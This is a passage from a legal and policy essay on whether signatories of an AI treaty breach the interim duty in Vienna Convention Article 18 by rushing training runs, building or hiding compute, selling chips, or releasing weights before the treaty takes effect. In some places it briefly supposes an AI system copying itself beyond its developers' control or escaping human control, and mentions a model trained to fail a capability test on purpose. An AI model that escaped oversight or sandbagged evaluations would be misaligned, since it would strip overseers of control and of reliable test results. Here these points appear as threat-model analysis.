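Finke's reasoning about the end of a treaty also applies to its beginning. Suppose a treaty took as long to enter into force as the INF Treaty did. A company that started building a copy of the first Colossus on the day of signing would finish 54 days before the treaty took effect. In those 54 days, running at half capacity, the copy could do about 230 times as much computation as the cap allows. A gigawatt site begun at signing would normally not be finished before the treaty took effect, even if the interval were as long as New START's. But many such sites are already partly built at any given time. If governments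 signed a treaty in January 2027 and it took effect ten months later, Google's Goodnight site, where work started in 2025, would by then have reached about 2 million H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's projections.

Ten months is also longer than the American lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months for leading models. If the United States stopped AI development when it signed and China did not, American laboratories could lose their whole advantage before the treaty bound either country. That gives each government a motive to let its companies continue, and perhaps to hurry them.

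### Whether a coming limit makes people hurry

The clearest example of hurrying comes from nuclear testing. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open. In *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, McCone (1958) then gave him a plan for the remaining weeks. He wrote that officials had reviewed their needs "in light of the anticipated test suspension" and chosen shots they could fire by the deadline. They wanted nine nuclear detonations in Nevada, six of which they had already planned, and up to seven tests of whether weapons were safe against accidents.

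Eisenhower approved, and the Nevada series kept growing, eventually to 37 tests, 29 of them in October. The testers cancelled one more because bad weather had delayed it past midnight on the last day. The Soviet Union carried out 19 tests between 30 September and 25 October, then two more in early November, after the American suspension had begun.

The United States conducted 77 tests in 1958, more than in its three previous record years combined. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes this partly to the approaching moratorium and partly to an arms race that was speeding up anyway. Nobody can say how many tests would have taken place without the deadline. The letter is better evidence of the deadline's effect than the total because it records the motive, but it directly accounts for only a few additional shots. It also records some restraint, since officials dropped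 a large missile warhead test in the Pacific after discussion with Eisenhower.

What weapons designers learned from nuclear tests in October 1958 was still useful in November, just as a model finished before a cap takes effect can still be used afterwards, at least under the Scher draft. But weapons laboratories knew the exact day they had to stop, while an AI laboratory rushing to finish a model before a treaty took effect would not know when legislatures would vote. That uncertainty could discourage a rush, or it could make companies start at once in case the vote came early. Once the last necessary ratification arrived, the date would be certain, and everyone would have 180 days' warning under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule or 60 under Miotti's draft.

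Governments ran the tests of 1958 themselves. The closest case with good data on how private firms behave is a fishing ban. On 1 January 2015, Kiribati, an island state in the Pacific, closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, which is about the size of California, to commercial fishing. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used satellite tracking of boats to count the hours spent fishing there each day from 2012 to 2016. It compared them with the hours spent fishing around Kiribati's other two island groups, 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, where boats catch mostly the same species of tuna under similar rules.

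Fishing followed almost the same trend in the reserve and the comparison area until August 2013. Internet searches suggest that people began to hear in September that the reserve might close completely. Fishing in the reserve then rose to 130% above the level predicted from the comparison area. The extra fishing before the closure equalled all the fishing that the ban prevented in its first year and a half. Adjusting for sea temperature did not change the result. McDermott and colleagues had not been sure they would find a rush, because in theory boats in open waters already fish until there is no profit left. They suspect that access rules and local knowledge gave some fleets an advantage that made it worth fishing more before the closure.

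*Unraveling the blue paradox* (Hanich, Rotjan and colleagues, 2018) argues that a strong El Niño, not the closure, caused the surge, which extended across several countries' waters and the high seas. The comparison area should cancel out a general rise in fishing, but El Niño moves tuna around, so it could have favoured one island group over another. A similar pattern appeared off the north-eastern United States, where tuna boats entered a new marine monument in the two months between its announcement in 2016 and its closure to them, at a season when they had not fished there before. But *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* found that fishing just outside the monument had risen to match, so the cause was good conditions that autumn rather than the coming closure.

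The Phoenix Islands study shows that private operators may rush before a ban, but its figure of 130% is much less certain. The figure also would not carry over to AI. Boats can reach the reserve from elsewhere within days, whereas leading AI companies already buy as many advanced chips as they can get, and they were racing each other before anyone proposed a treaty. They could, however, quickly move chips from serving customers to training. They would have a stronger reason to rush than the fishermen had, because a model can earn money for years, while a catch sells only once.

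The same difficulty would arise in judging a signatory's good faith. If an American company trained a model five times larger in the year after signature, the increase would match the existing trend. The other signatories would need something like McCone's letter, or a sudden break from the company's earlier plans, to show that the treaty had prompted the increase.

### Cases of stopping early

Some states have halted an activity before any treaty required it. At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt to nuclear testing, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. But the Soviet Union had just carried out ten tests between 13 and 22 March, and it resumed testing after six months, at the end of September. The United States kept testing throughout the summer.

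The test ban of the 1990s fared better. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before negotiations on the treaty opened in 1994. France and China kept testing during the negotiations. France completed a final series of six tests in January 1996, and China tested for the last time that July, eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature. All five then signed, and none of them announced another test explosion for at least the next 25 years, although the treaty was never in force during that time.

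The five states' restraint is the most encouraging precedent for an interval, but all five already had working weapons when they stopped testing, and the United States had conducted more than a thousand nuclear tests. An AI laboratory has no comparable point at which it has learned enough, because each model is mainly a step towards the next one and a competitor's release can make it obsolete within months.

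## Would a large training run break the duty?

A laboratory with a large cluster could finish several record-sized training runs between its government's signature and the treaty's entry into force. Whether such a run would breach the interim duty is an open question. Rydberg writes that no court or tribunal has ever found a violation of Article 18 itself. Any answer therefore applies general rules to hypothetical facts, and a court could reject it. For simplicity, this section covers only a signatory that is bound by Article 18 and whose government carries out the run itself, because private companies raise a separate problem.

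### The argument for a breach

The best argument that a run would breach the duty has three premises:

1. The treaty exists to keep AI below a dangerous level of capability.
2. The run would produce a system above that level.
3. The treaty could not undo this once it entered into force.

If all three are true, the run defeats the treaty's object and purpose. The argument's main strength is that it does not rely on the training cap. Article 18 does not require a signatory to comply early, so it would not be enough to show that the run used more computation than the treaty will allow. The run is closer to Ago's example of a state that destroys works of art before it has to return them. The treaty can still enter into force, but too late to achieve its purpose. The argument could therefore succeed even on the narrowest reading of "defeat".

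### A purpose with a starting date

The Scher draft's purpose is easy to establish. Svetličič (2015), in *Obligation of a State Not to Defeat the Object and Purpose*, borrows a definition that the International Law Commission adopted for another part of the Vienna Convention. Under it, a state defeats a treaty's purpose if it harms an essential element of the treaty that is "necessary to its general tenor" and so damages the treaty's reason for existing. Preventing dangerous AI is plainly an essential element of the Scher draft, because the preamble states an expectation that superintelligence would kill everyone. A particular number of FLOP is probably not essential, since the draft's technical body can change it.

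The caps bind states only from entry into force, but that date does not entitle signatories to destroy beforehand what the caps are meant to protect. A signatory's lawyers would answer that the states agreed on a starting date as well as a purpose, so a promise to keep AI below some level from June does not cover March. If that were right, Article 18 would have no effect.

Some lawyers interpret the duty much more broadly. Rydberg quotes an article by Michie on arms control treaties, which argued that signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to observe most of its basic prohibitions before it entered into force, including those on developing and producing the weapons. If the same were true of an AI treaty, signatories might have to observe its cap before it entered into force. Rydberg's own account of Article 18 is narrower and sets a high threshold for a breach. The comparison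 is also imperfect, because the convention exists to abolish chemical weapons themselves, whereas a run above the cap is only a sign of the danger that an AI treaty exists to prevent.

Svetličič adds that if states had to apply a treaty before it was in force, ratification would be meaningless. This is a good answer to the claim that every run above the cap is a breach. If signature alone imposed the cap, a government could commit its country to the treaty's central term before the legislature had voted. It is a weaker answer to the argument from danger. Under that argument, a signatory could still train hundreds of models above the cap as long as none was dangerous, and ratification would still add the cap, the chip register and the inspectors.

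### Who can tell that a run is dangerous?

It is much harder to show that a particular run would produce a dangerous system. Crossing the Scher draft's cap proves little, because the cap includes a safety margin. The draft limits training operations as a substitute for limiting what models can do, because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. So neither an accuser nor a government deciding whether to start a run can infer danger from its size.

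This uncertainty matters because Article 18 covers acts that "would defeat" a treaty. An earlier version covered acts "tending to" frustrate it, until Australia and the United States proposed the change at the Vienna conference in 1968. "Tending to" might have covered a training run with a one in ten chance of ruining the treaty, while "would" suggests that the run must be at least likely to ruin it. The change in wording is not conclusive, because Svetličič reports that the chairman of the drafting committee described it as a drafting change for clarity.

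The best reply is that an AI treaty is a precaution. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. If the treaty's purpose is to stop states from taking that gamble, a state that takes it defeats that purpose even when the model turns out to be harmless. But every frontier training run takes some part of that gamble, so by this reasoning signatories would again be under an early ban on all of them.

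Asking what the government knew seems more promising. Large runs last for weeks or months, and developers can test the partly trained model during that time. Under the Scher draft, the technical body could demand copies of a model during a monitored run and order a pause if it found "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Nobody could issue that order before the treaty took effect, but a government could look at the same evidence. If tests showed that a half-trained model could already do the work of AI researchers, a government that let the run continue would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

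### Whether a treaty could undo the run

A state that has trained a model can still delete it before the treaty binds, or lock the only copies in a vault under foreign seals, whereas a destroyed painting cannot be recovered. States have made bigger sacrifices for arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and START I required Washington and Moscow each to phase out more than four thousand warheads. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents for setting limits below what states already possess, and a model above the cap could be given up as the surplus battleships were.

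Deleting a model is harder to verify than scrapping a battleship, because model weights fit on ordinary storage drives and inspectors cannot be sure that a laboratory has deleted every copy. The Scher draft would have officials supervise the destruction of chips and record it in a certificate, but it sets out no such procedure for weights. Even after deletion, the laboratory would keep what it learned from the run and what the model produced, which might include better training methods or data for smaller models that stay under the cap. Deleting the laboratory's copies would also be no remedy if the system had already copied itself to computers that its developers do not control.

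A signatory could strengthen its defence by promising, before the run began, to delete or lock away the model if the treaty took effect. Few governments would make that promise, because the usual reason to rush a run is to have the model once the treaty applies.

The Scher draft exempts older models, evidently to allow for large runs that had already happened, and this gives the signatory a second defence. Following the court's reasoning about Germany's sale of property in the Upper Silesia case, a signatory could argue that owning a large model before entry into force cannot be wrong if owning it later is lawful. The analogy is not exact, because the complaint is about training the model, which the treaty would forbid a party to do.

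Svetličič draws the opposite inference from the case, that if the treaty had taken away Germany's right to sell, selling beforehand would have been an abuse. The court did not decide that, and if it were a general rule, every upcoming prohibition would apply immediately. A better reply is based on the reason for the exemption. Scher and colleagues had in mind models that were often already public and not obviously dangerous to run. A new, dangerous system held in secret would fit the wording of the exemption but not the reasoning behind it.

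The claim that the treaty could not undo the training run is weak for an ordinary large model. Other governments might never be certain that every copy was gone, but a treaty that allows dozens of old models to remain can still work with one more.

### When a lead becomes a defeat

Suppose a training run endangers nobody but gives its owner the best model in the world. The owner will have more to offer and less to fear when the parties negotiate over inspections or new caps. Article 18 does not forbid signatories to improve their bargaining position. The treaty can still enter into force, and every party can still obey it. Other legislatures might even ratify sooner because of the new model, which would fit Klabbers's point that conduct contrary to a treaty can show why the treaty is needed.

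The other signatories could reply that a treaty of mutual limits is largely a balance between the parties. The Commission's definition supports this reply, since it defines a treaty's "general tenor" as the balance of rights and obligations that make up the treaty's substance. A state that pulls far ahead and then asks the others to stop has changed that balance. The others may then refuse to ratify, and the treaty would fail. In another passage that Rydberg quotes, Michie notes that signatories of arms control treaties "will keenly observe each other's conduct" and that this may influence their decision to ratify.

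Refusing to ratify is still each state's own choice, and it would be odd if a signatory's duty depended on how easily its rivals took offence. A lead should count as defeating the treaty only if it is so large that the treaty can no longer give the other states what they signed for. A lead of several months would not be enough on its own, but a model that could design its successors without further large runs might be.

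The argument that a large training run would breach the duty therefore fails in most cases, usually because nobody can show that the particular model is dangerous, but it succeeds for the few runs that would bring about most of what the treaty is meant to prevent.

### Whether motive matters

Even if this argument does not show that a training run breaks the duty, the run may still look like cheating. Lawyers disagree about whether that is enough for a breach, or even relevant. Lauterpacht's draft of the article covered acts "intended substantially to impair" the signed undertaking. His successors, Gerald Fitzmaurice and Humphrey Waldock, both wrote of acts "calculated to" harm the treaty's objects. The later phrases, "tending to" and "would defeat", do not mention intention. At Vienna, the American delegate complained that "tending to" did not reflect intention well enough, while the Dutch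 delegate objected that the proposed replacement would weaken the element of intention further.

Svetličič concludes from this history that a breach must be objectively apparent but that an accuser must also show some intention. The British treaty lawyer Anthony Aust, whom he cites, thinks the test is objective and needs no proof of bad faith. The arbitrators in *Tecmed v Mexico*, an investment dispute, took a middle position, remarking that negligence or disregard for a treaty's principles could be enough.

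These differences matter most when a government sincerely but wrongly believes that its model will be safe. Aust would not accept that belief as a defence if the run defeated the treaty, but Svetličič might. On the arbitrators' view, much would depend on whether the government had taken reasonable care, for instance by testing the model during training.

### Five training runs

The table shows how the impossibility, intent and expectations readings of "defeat" apply to five runs under a treaty like the Scher draft. Only the run in the last row produces a system much more dangerous than those already in use. The verdicts are inferences from the readings and not settled law.

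| Training run | Impossibility reading | Intent reading | Expectations reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly over the cap | No breach | No breach | No breach if such models were already common |
| Under way at signature | No breach | No breach, unless the state timed it to beat the signing | No breach if the other signatories knew of it |
| Started after signature to finish before the cap binds | No breach | Possible breach, if evidence shows an aim to undercut the treaty | Probable breach if it departs sharply from earlier plans and others held back |
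| Secret | No breach from secrecy alone | Probable breach if the state hid it from the other signatories | Probable breach if the treaty depends on verification |
| Yields a system that could automate AI research or escape control | Probable breach if controls on training no longer work | Breach only if the state knew of the danger or ignored warnings | Probable breach |

A run of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly over the cap, would produce a model much like dozens that existed before the treaty. In 2010 Eleanor Sharpston, an Advocate General at the European Union's Court of Justice, considered what a state owes before it joins the Union. She wrote that a single act that conflicts with a coming obligation would not normally expose the state to proceedings later (quoted in Svetličič). The expectations reading would be somewhat stricter if negotiators had set the cap above every existing model, since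 this run would then be the first to cross it.

**A run under way at signature.** Jonas and Saunders hold that the duty preserves the status quo, which includes a run that has already begun. According to Svetličič, their test is whether the conduct conflicts with the treaty and is new. He objects that a state that had always executed prisoners could then continue after signing a ban on the death penalty. Similarly, a laboratory could start a training run the day before the signing and keep extending it. An extension that nobody had planned at signature should count as new conduct.

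The laboratory would also have to finish the run before the treaty took effect, because a party to the Scher draft that discovers a run above the limits must halt it and may resume it only with the technical body's approval. The laboratory could not avoid the halt by calling the remainder further training of an existing model, because such training has its own, lower cap.

The readings differ most clearly over a run timed to finish before the cap binds. On the impossibility reading, the motive is irrelevant, and the treaty can still work with one more model trained before the cap. On the intent reading, the timing is suspicious, as it was in *Opel Austria*. But people commonly finish lawful projects before a ban begins, and a state can want to beat a deadline without wanting to harm the treaty. An accuser would need further evidence, such as a cabinet paper showing that the run was meant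 to lock in a lead while the other signatories held back.

Whether the other signatories' laboratories are racing is also decisive on the expectations reading. No government can claim that it relied on the others' restraint if every signatory's laboratories are racing. But if all the signatories except one have slowed down, that one resembles the state in Lachs's example that enlarged its army.

**A secret run.** Secrecy alone is weak evidence of bad faith, because AI companies routinely keep details of their training from competitors. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates of training computation for only some of the leading models. Hiding the run from other signatories is more serious, for example if a government lies to them or disguises a data centre. The draft would prohibit deliberate concealment from satellites and other national means of verification only once it is in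 force, but a government that hid a run before then would still find it hard to explain why, unless the model had a military use.

Secrecy would also undermine the exemption for older models, because the amount of training allowed depends on when a model was created. If nobody outside a laboratory knew that a model existed when the treaty took effect, its owner could finish training it a year later and claim the exemption. Such secrecy gives the other signatories a real grievance on the expectations reading, even if the model is harmless.

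If a training run yields a dangerous system, the impossibility reading, usually the most lenient, can be stricter than the intent reading. Scher and colleagues warn that a system able to automate much of AI development could find more efficient training methods, which would make up for limits on hardware. The parties could then obey every cap and still fail to stop progress. They could try to monitor how everyone used such systems, so performance would not be strictly impossible, but they would need a different and far more intrusive treaty. Even that might not help if a system escaped human control and nobody could shut it down.

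A government that caused this by accident would not have shown intent to harm the treaty. It could also partly answer the claim that it betrayed expectations. Many laboratories openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at every intellectual task, so the other signatories could not call the attempt a surprise. They could say, however, that they had signed to gain time and that the run took it away.

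The clearest proof that a large training run broke the duty would come after the damage. Before the run, its opponents could offer only forecasts and early test results. A rule that identifies a breach only after a system has escaped may establish blame, but it gives a government little help in deciding whether to start the run.

In any of these cases, a government could free itself from the duty beforehand by announcing that it no longer intended to join the treaty. Svetličič argues that such an announcement ends the duty only for the future, so a state that made it after completing the run would still be responsible for the run. He also argues that the run itself cannot count as the announcement, because acts that Article 18 prohibits would then end the prohibition.

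### How the answer depends on the treaty

The claim that a large training run breaks the duty is strongest when the treaty is meant to halt AI progress. The states would be trying to keep AI capabilities close to their level at signing, and a run that produced a clearly better model would partly defeat that aim. The text would still have to show which level it froze. If it froze capabilities at whatever level laboratories had reached when the treaty entered into force, a signatory could argue that its run had only raised the level at which the freeze would begin.

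The Scher draft has features of such a treaty. It defines dangerous AI activities to include "precursor steps" as well as the final creation of superintelligence, and it limits research as well as computation. But its exemption for older models is evidence against reading it as such a treaty.

If a treaty only caps the scale of training, a signatory that has finished a large run can still obey the cap on its next one. This is true even if the run was a hundred times over the limit, unless the resulting model is dangerous in itself. A claim of breach would usually have to rely on bad faith or concealment, and a signatory that trained openly and at its usual pace would probably not be in breach.

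Negotiators might instead leave training unrestricted until an agreed warning sign appeared, such as a model passing a test of its ability to do AI research. The pause order in the Scher draft is similar, but would apply only to runs that inspectors were already monitoring. The reasoning in the Upper Silesia case would apply closely to a treaty that relied only on such a trigger. Until the sign appeared, even parties could train as they liked, so a signatory could hardly defeat the treaty by doing the same. If its model then passed the test, the limits would apply as soon as the treaty entered into force, as the negotiators intended.

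The interim duty would then mainly protect the trigger for the limits. A signatory could keep the limits from starting by falsifying its test results or training a model to fail the test on purpose. A very large training run could also take a model from well below the trigger to far beyond it before anyone tested it, so the limits would begin only after the system they were meant to prevent existed.

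## Would building compute or releasing a model break the duty?

Besides training models, a signatory could rush to build data centres, sell chips abroad, or publish models and the methods behind them before a treaty binds it. Whether a training run broke the duty depended largely on whether the treaty could undo the result once it took effect. Building compute is much easier to undo than releasing a model, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The cases below again assume that Article 18 binds the signatory and that its government itself takes the action.

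### Limits on using chips and limits on owning them

Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set a threshold on training computation, which doesn't limit how many chips a state may own. The Scher draft lets factories keep making AI chips as long as inspectors can track each new one to a declared facility. If inspectors can't tell what the chips in a facility are doing, the owner has to switch them off. Under such a treaty, a larger stock of chips would mainly add to the inspectors' work.

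A treaty could instead limit how many chips each state may hold. The Scher draft sets no such limit, but its governing council could cap yearly chip production to prevent stockpiling. The concern is "breakout", in which a state abandons the treaty and tries to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it.

If the treaty limits holdings, the effect of a buildup depends on how negotiators write the limit. Suppose two signatories each own ten million H100-equivalents, and one doubles its stock before the treaty binds. If the treaty allows each state five million, both still end up with five million, and the state that built more has more to give up. If the treaty requires each to halve its stock, one ends up with ten million and the other with five million. Freezing holdings at their level when the treaty enters into force would also preserve the two-to-one lead. Under either of the last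 two rules, a buildup changes what both sides get, like the enlarged army in Lachs's example.

States have tried to improve their position in this way before. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed on 19 November 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other weapons west of the Ural Mountains. *The CFE Treaty* reports that the Soviet Union had already moved tens of thousands of weapons to storage east of the Urals, partly because it was withdrawing from central Europe anyway and partly to avoid destroying them. American officials had expected the treaty to eliminate some 100,000 pieces of Soviet equipment, but more than half of that had already left Europe. None of this could have breached the interim duty, because nobody had signed yet. A government that expected a limit on chips could likewise do most of its building during the talks.

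### A declared gigawatt site

Suppose a signatory opens a gigawatt data centre during the interval, tells the other signatories where it is, and fills it with a million H100-equivalents. The site could exceed the Scher draft's main cap within an hour, but so could the largest existing sites, and the treaty would treat the new one the same way. Scher and colleagues say that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide. Inspectors could visit on the treaty's first day and check that the chips were running old models or nothing.

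The other signatories could still complain about losing warning time. A state with one such site would need about twelve days to match the largest training run on public record, and a state with two would need about six. Losing six days of warning might matter in a crisis, but it is hard to argue that this defeats a treaty that would have allowed the first site anyway.

If the treaty halved or froze holdings, the same site would be a more plausible breach. But a gigawatt site usually takes about two years to build, so one that opens soon after signing was probably already under construction at the time. If the other states could see it on satellite images and signed anyway, they can hardly say that it betrayed their expectations. They would have a stronger complaint against a state that announced ten new sites the week after signing.

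### Hidden sites and scattered chips

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. On that view, 100,000 H100-equivalents hidden from inspectors can do more harm to a treaty than a million that inspectors visit every day. They also expect Washington and Beijing to each assume that the other is hiding chips. Every discovery that a government has hidden a site makes this suspicion more reasonable, and inspecting the known sites cannot remove it.

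Keeping quiet about a data centre would not by itself be a breach. Signatories have no duty to declare their data centres before the treaty binds them, and armed forces rarely publicise theirs. The case for a breach becomes serious when a government tries to deceive, for instance by masking a site's heat from satellites or telling other signatories that the site is a warehouse.

The closest precedent comes from SALT II, the unratified nuclear arms treaty of 1979, which banned deliberate concealment that would impede the other side's verification. In January 1984 President Reagan reported to Congress that the Soviet Union was encrypting the radio signals from its missile tests in a way that impeded verification (Reagan Library, 1984). The United States had made clear in 1981 that it would not ratify the treaty. Until then, according to the published summary of the findings, both countries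 had been obliged under international law not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and the encryption had violated that obligation.

This was one government's accusation against its main rival, and no court tested it. It also doesn't prove that concealment is worse than building weapons. The same summary found a "probable violation" of the duty in the suspected deployment of a banned missile, the SS-16, and the only doubt it stated was about the evidence. But the United States did treat interference with verification as a breach in itself, whether or not it had allowed the Soviet Union to gain any extra weapons.

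Hiding the data centre could mislead states that are still deciding whether to ratify. Their legislatures may accept a limit, or a modest inspection budget, that they would have refused had they known about the site. If the interim duty exists to keep the bargain unchanged while legislatures consider it, as Jonas and Saunders argue, deceiving them about what each state owns is among the main things it forbids. A defender of the hidden site could object that the duty adds nothing, because a government that declares the site when the treaty takes effect has done no lasting harm, and one that keeps it hidden breaks the treaty itself. This objection overlooks the legislatures that vote before the site is declared.

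Scattering chips can damage verification without any deception. The Scher draft's register covers clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents. If a government split a site of 100,000 into 6,250 groups of 16, kept them apart and did not network them, each would be too small for the register. Scher and colleagues expect sites of 10,000 to be fairly easy to find, but those below 100 might be quite difficult.

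A government can have good reasons to scatter chips. Hospitals and universities may want their own, and the government may fear that an enemy will bomb a large site. Record-keeping matters most. If the government can gather the chips again within the 120 days that the draft allows for consolidation, it has made its task slower but not impossible. If it sells them to thousands of buyers and keeps no records, a later government might be unable to account for them accurately. This is the only buildup of compute that might count as a breach even on the impossibility reading, although the draft's exemption for small groups would give the state a defence.

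An older version of the duty would have more easily covered a state that hides or scatters its chips. A draft article printed with the International Law Commission's *Text of articles tentatively adopted by the Commission at its third session* (1951) used the Harvard project's wording, under which signatories should avoid action that would make performance "by any party" impossible or more difficult. Under the Scher draft, the parties share the task of monitoring how each of them consolidates its chips, so a state that hides or scatters its own makes the other parties' work harder too. But the jurist who submitted the article to the Commission thought it stated a moral duty, not a legal one, and the final text of Article 18 has only the word "defeat".

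The Soviet Union also tried to avoid the 1990 limits on conventional weapons by changing which units held them. At signature it left more than 6,000 weapons out of its count. Most belonged to naval infantry, coastal defence and missile units, and Moscow argued that the treaty's counting rules did not apply to these. The other 21 signatories rejected the argument, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, an official commentary on the settlement. Several governments, including that of the United States, held up ratification. In June 1991 Moscow gave a legally binding promise to hold these forces to their levels on the day of signature, make cuts to offset the naval and coastal weapons, and admit inspectors to those units. The episode shows that states take such manoeuvres seriously, but it is not a precedent for calling them a breach of the interim duty, because the commentary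 describes a dispute about counting rules that the two sides settled without either giving up its legal position.

### Chips sold to a state outside the treaty

If a signatory sells 100,000 chips to a country that has refused to join the treaty, it loses control of them and the other parties will never be able to inspect them, even if the signatory later ratifies and obeys every article. The sale resembles an example from Lauterpacht that Rydberg recounts, in which a state agrees to cede territory and, before ratifying, disposes of the public property there that would have passed to the new owner.

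The harm fades faster than in Lauterpacht's example, because AI chips typically last only a few years. A chip factory could produce chips for many years, so the Scher draft is stricter about the machines that make them. Parties could normally sell chips to each other, but selling chip-making equipment would need the agreement of the whole governing council. A signatory that exported such equipment to a determined outsider would therefore be easier to accuse than one that exported chips.

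But until a treaty enters into force, every state is outside it. If the buyer joins later, inspectors will find the chips in its data centres and the sale will have done no damage. The accusation holds only against a sale to a state that has clearly refused to join, or that the seller has good reason to think will refuse. A signatory could also rent out its chips instead of selling them. The Scher draft would still let outsiders rent chips in member states, under monitoring, and a government can end a rental on the day the treaty binds it.

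Michie took a broad view of what signatories of the Chemical Weapons Convention owed each other, and applied it to the treaty's ban on transferring the weapons. If the same applied to AI, signatories would immediately have to stop selling chips to outsiders. The comparison is weak because chemical weapons have no lawful buyers, whereas companies use most AI chips for work that the Scher draft would permit.

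### What a release gives away

Most people use the leading models through servers that the developer controls, so the developer can withdraw access within hours. If a signatory launches a powerful new service and closes it when the treaty takes effect, the launch will leave very little to undo. Customers will keep the answers they saved, and some may have used them to train smaller models, but they will not have the model itself.

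The Scher draft relies on the fact that large training runs need many chips, but after an open-weight release, anyone who downloads the model's weights can skip that training. Sixteen H100s, the most that an owner could keep unregistered, would need about a thousand years to repeat a run as large as Grok 4's. If a government published the weights from a run of that size, the owner of those 16 chips could have the model the same day. The owner could probably run it too, since 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

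Whether the release defeats a treaty depends on the treaty's purpose. If the purpose is only to stop larger training runs, the release leaves the cap intact. If the treaty is meant to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, or if it requires parties to give up their large models, as Miotti's draft does, the state has permanently given up control of what it promised to control. That is close to Ago's example of the destroyed works of art.

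Publishing a training method is just as permanent and can do more damage to the caps, because anyone can use a method to train many models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. If a government laboratory published another advance of that size, 16 chips could do in a little over three months what had taken two years. To keep the same control, the parties would have to lower the threshold for registering clusters from 16 chips to about two.

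Publishing a method that let small clusters train one model together over ordinary internet connections could be even worse. The register exempts small clusters on the assumption that nobody can usefully combine them, so publishing such a method would have much the same effect as scattering every state's chips at once. Few publications would have an effect nearly this large. Publishing minor improvements is ordinary science, and the other signatories would have expected it to continue when they signed.

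### What a release adds to what is already public

Releasing a model gives away very little if people can already download a similar one, so the effect of a release depends on how far the model is ahead of the best public weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time since a closed model on public sale first reached the leading open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

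Estimates of how far open models lag behind the leading models vary with the measure. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate may be more accurate. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, and a government that released one of those models would give up a longer lead.

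On these figures, a signatory would have a good defence if it released a model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro. But if it released the best closed model in the world, the public would get a model that good perhaps three months, or perhaps ten, earlier than it otherwise would have.

However, all these estimates apply to a world where open-weight developers keep training larger models. A treaty that stopped them from doing so would also stop them from catching up. Suppose the treaty takes effect ten months after signing, and open-weight models are three months behind. If a signatory releases its best model in the first seven months, open-weight developers will probably match it before the treaty takes effect, so the release will make little difference. But a release in the last week would make public a model that the cap might have kept out of public hands for as long as the treaty lasted. The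 argument that a release breaches the duty therefore gets stronger as entry into force approaches.

The other signatories would also find it hard to claim that a release surprised them. Chinese developers already publish the strongest open weights, and Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If China and the United States had allowed such releases for years and then signed a treaty that did not mention them, they could hardly claim to have relied on the releases stopping.

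### Ranking the three kinds of conduct

The case for a breach is strongest for irreversible model releases, weaker for training runs, and weakest for openly built compute. This ranking depends on how much a signatory could still undo before the treaty bound it. Hidden and scattered chips are an exception, ranking above most training runs because they undermine verification. The table applies this reasoning to particular acts under a treaty like the Scher draft. Its verdicts are inferences, since no court has ruled on anything similar.

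| Act during the interval | What the signatory could still undo | Case for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a method that makes training far cheaper, or lets small clusters train together | Nothing | Strong |
| Releasing weights far ahead of any already public | Nothing | Strong if the treaty aims to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading |
| Hiding chips, or scattering them without records | Part of it | Fairly strong |
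| Selling chips to a state that refuses to join | Very little | Moderate, and stronger for chip-making machines |
| A large training run | Most of it, by deleting or locking away the model | Weak, unless the system is dangerous in itself |
| Building a declared data centre | Nearly all of it | Weak, unless the treaty halves or freezes holdings |
| Offering a model through servers | Nearly all of it | Very weak |

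American practice gives some reason to place training runs higher. The summary that the Reagan Library published also covered a 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which neither side had ratified ten years later. It explained that the interim duty applied, then found that several Soviet tests had probably exceeded the limit and called this a "likely violation" of legal obligations under the treaty. If exceeding an unratified limit on nuclear tests is a breach, exceeding an unratified training cap might be one too, whatever happened to the model afterward. But each side had separately said that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit, so the United States had more than a Soviet signature to rely on.

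The strongest objection is that the ranking measures permanence, while the duty concerns the bargain between states. In old examples such as the fortified frontier, one signatory gains at another's expense. A government that publishes its best model gives up its own lead, and every other signatory can download the weights immediately, so it is hard to call this bad faith or to name a state it cheated. A government that secretly doubles its chips before a freeze does gain at the other signatories' expense, even though it could dismantle them the following year.

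This objection succeeds for a treaty whose main purpose is to keep a balance between rivals, and under such a treaty a buildup of chips should rank above a release. The objection is much weaker against a treaty like the Scher draft, whose purpose is to prevent a danger to everyone. If states have agreed that nobody should have something, including themselves, a state that shares it equally is not giving the others what they signed for. An accuser would still have to show that the released model or method brought the danger substantially closer, which would be hard to prove for a model three months ahead of the public ones.

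## Does the duty reach private AI companies?

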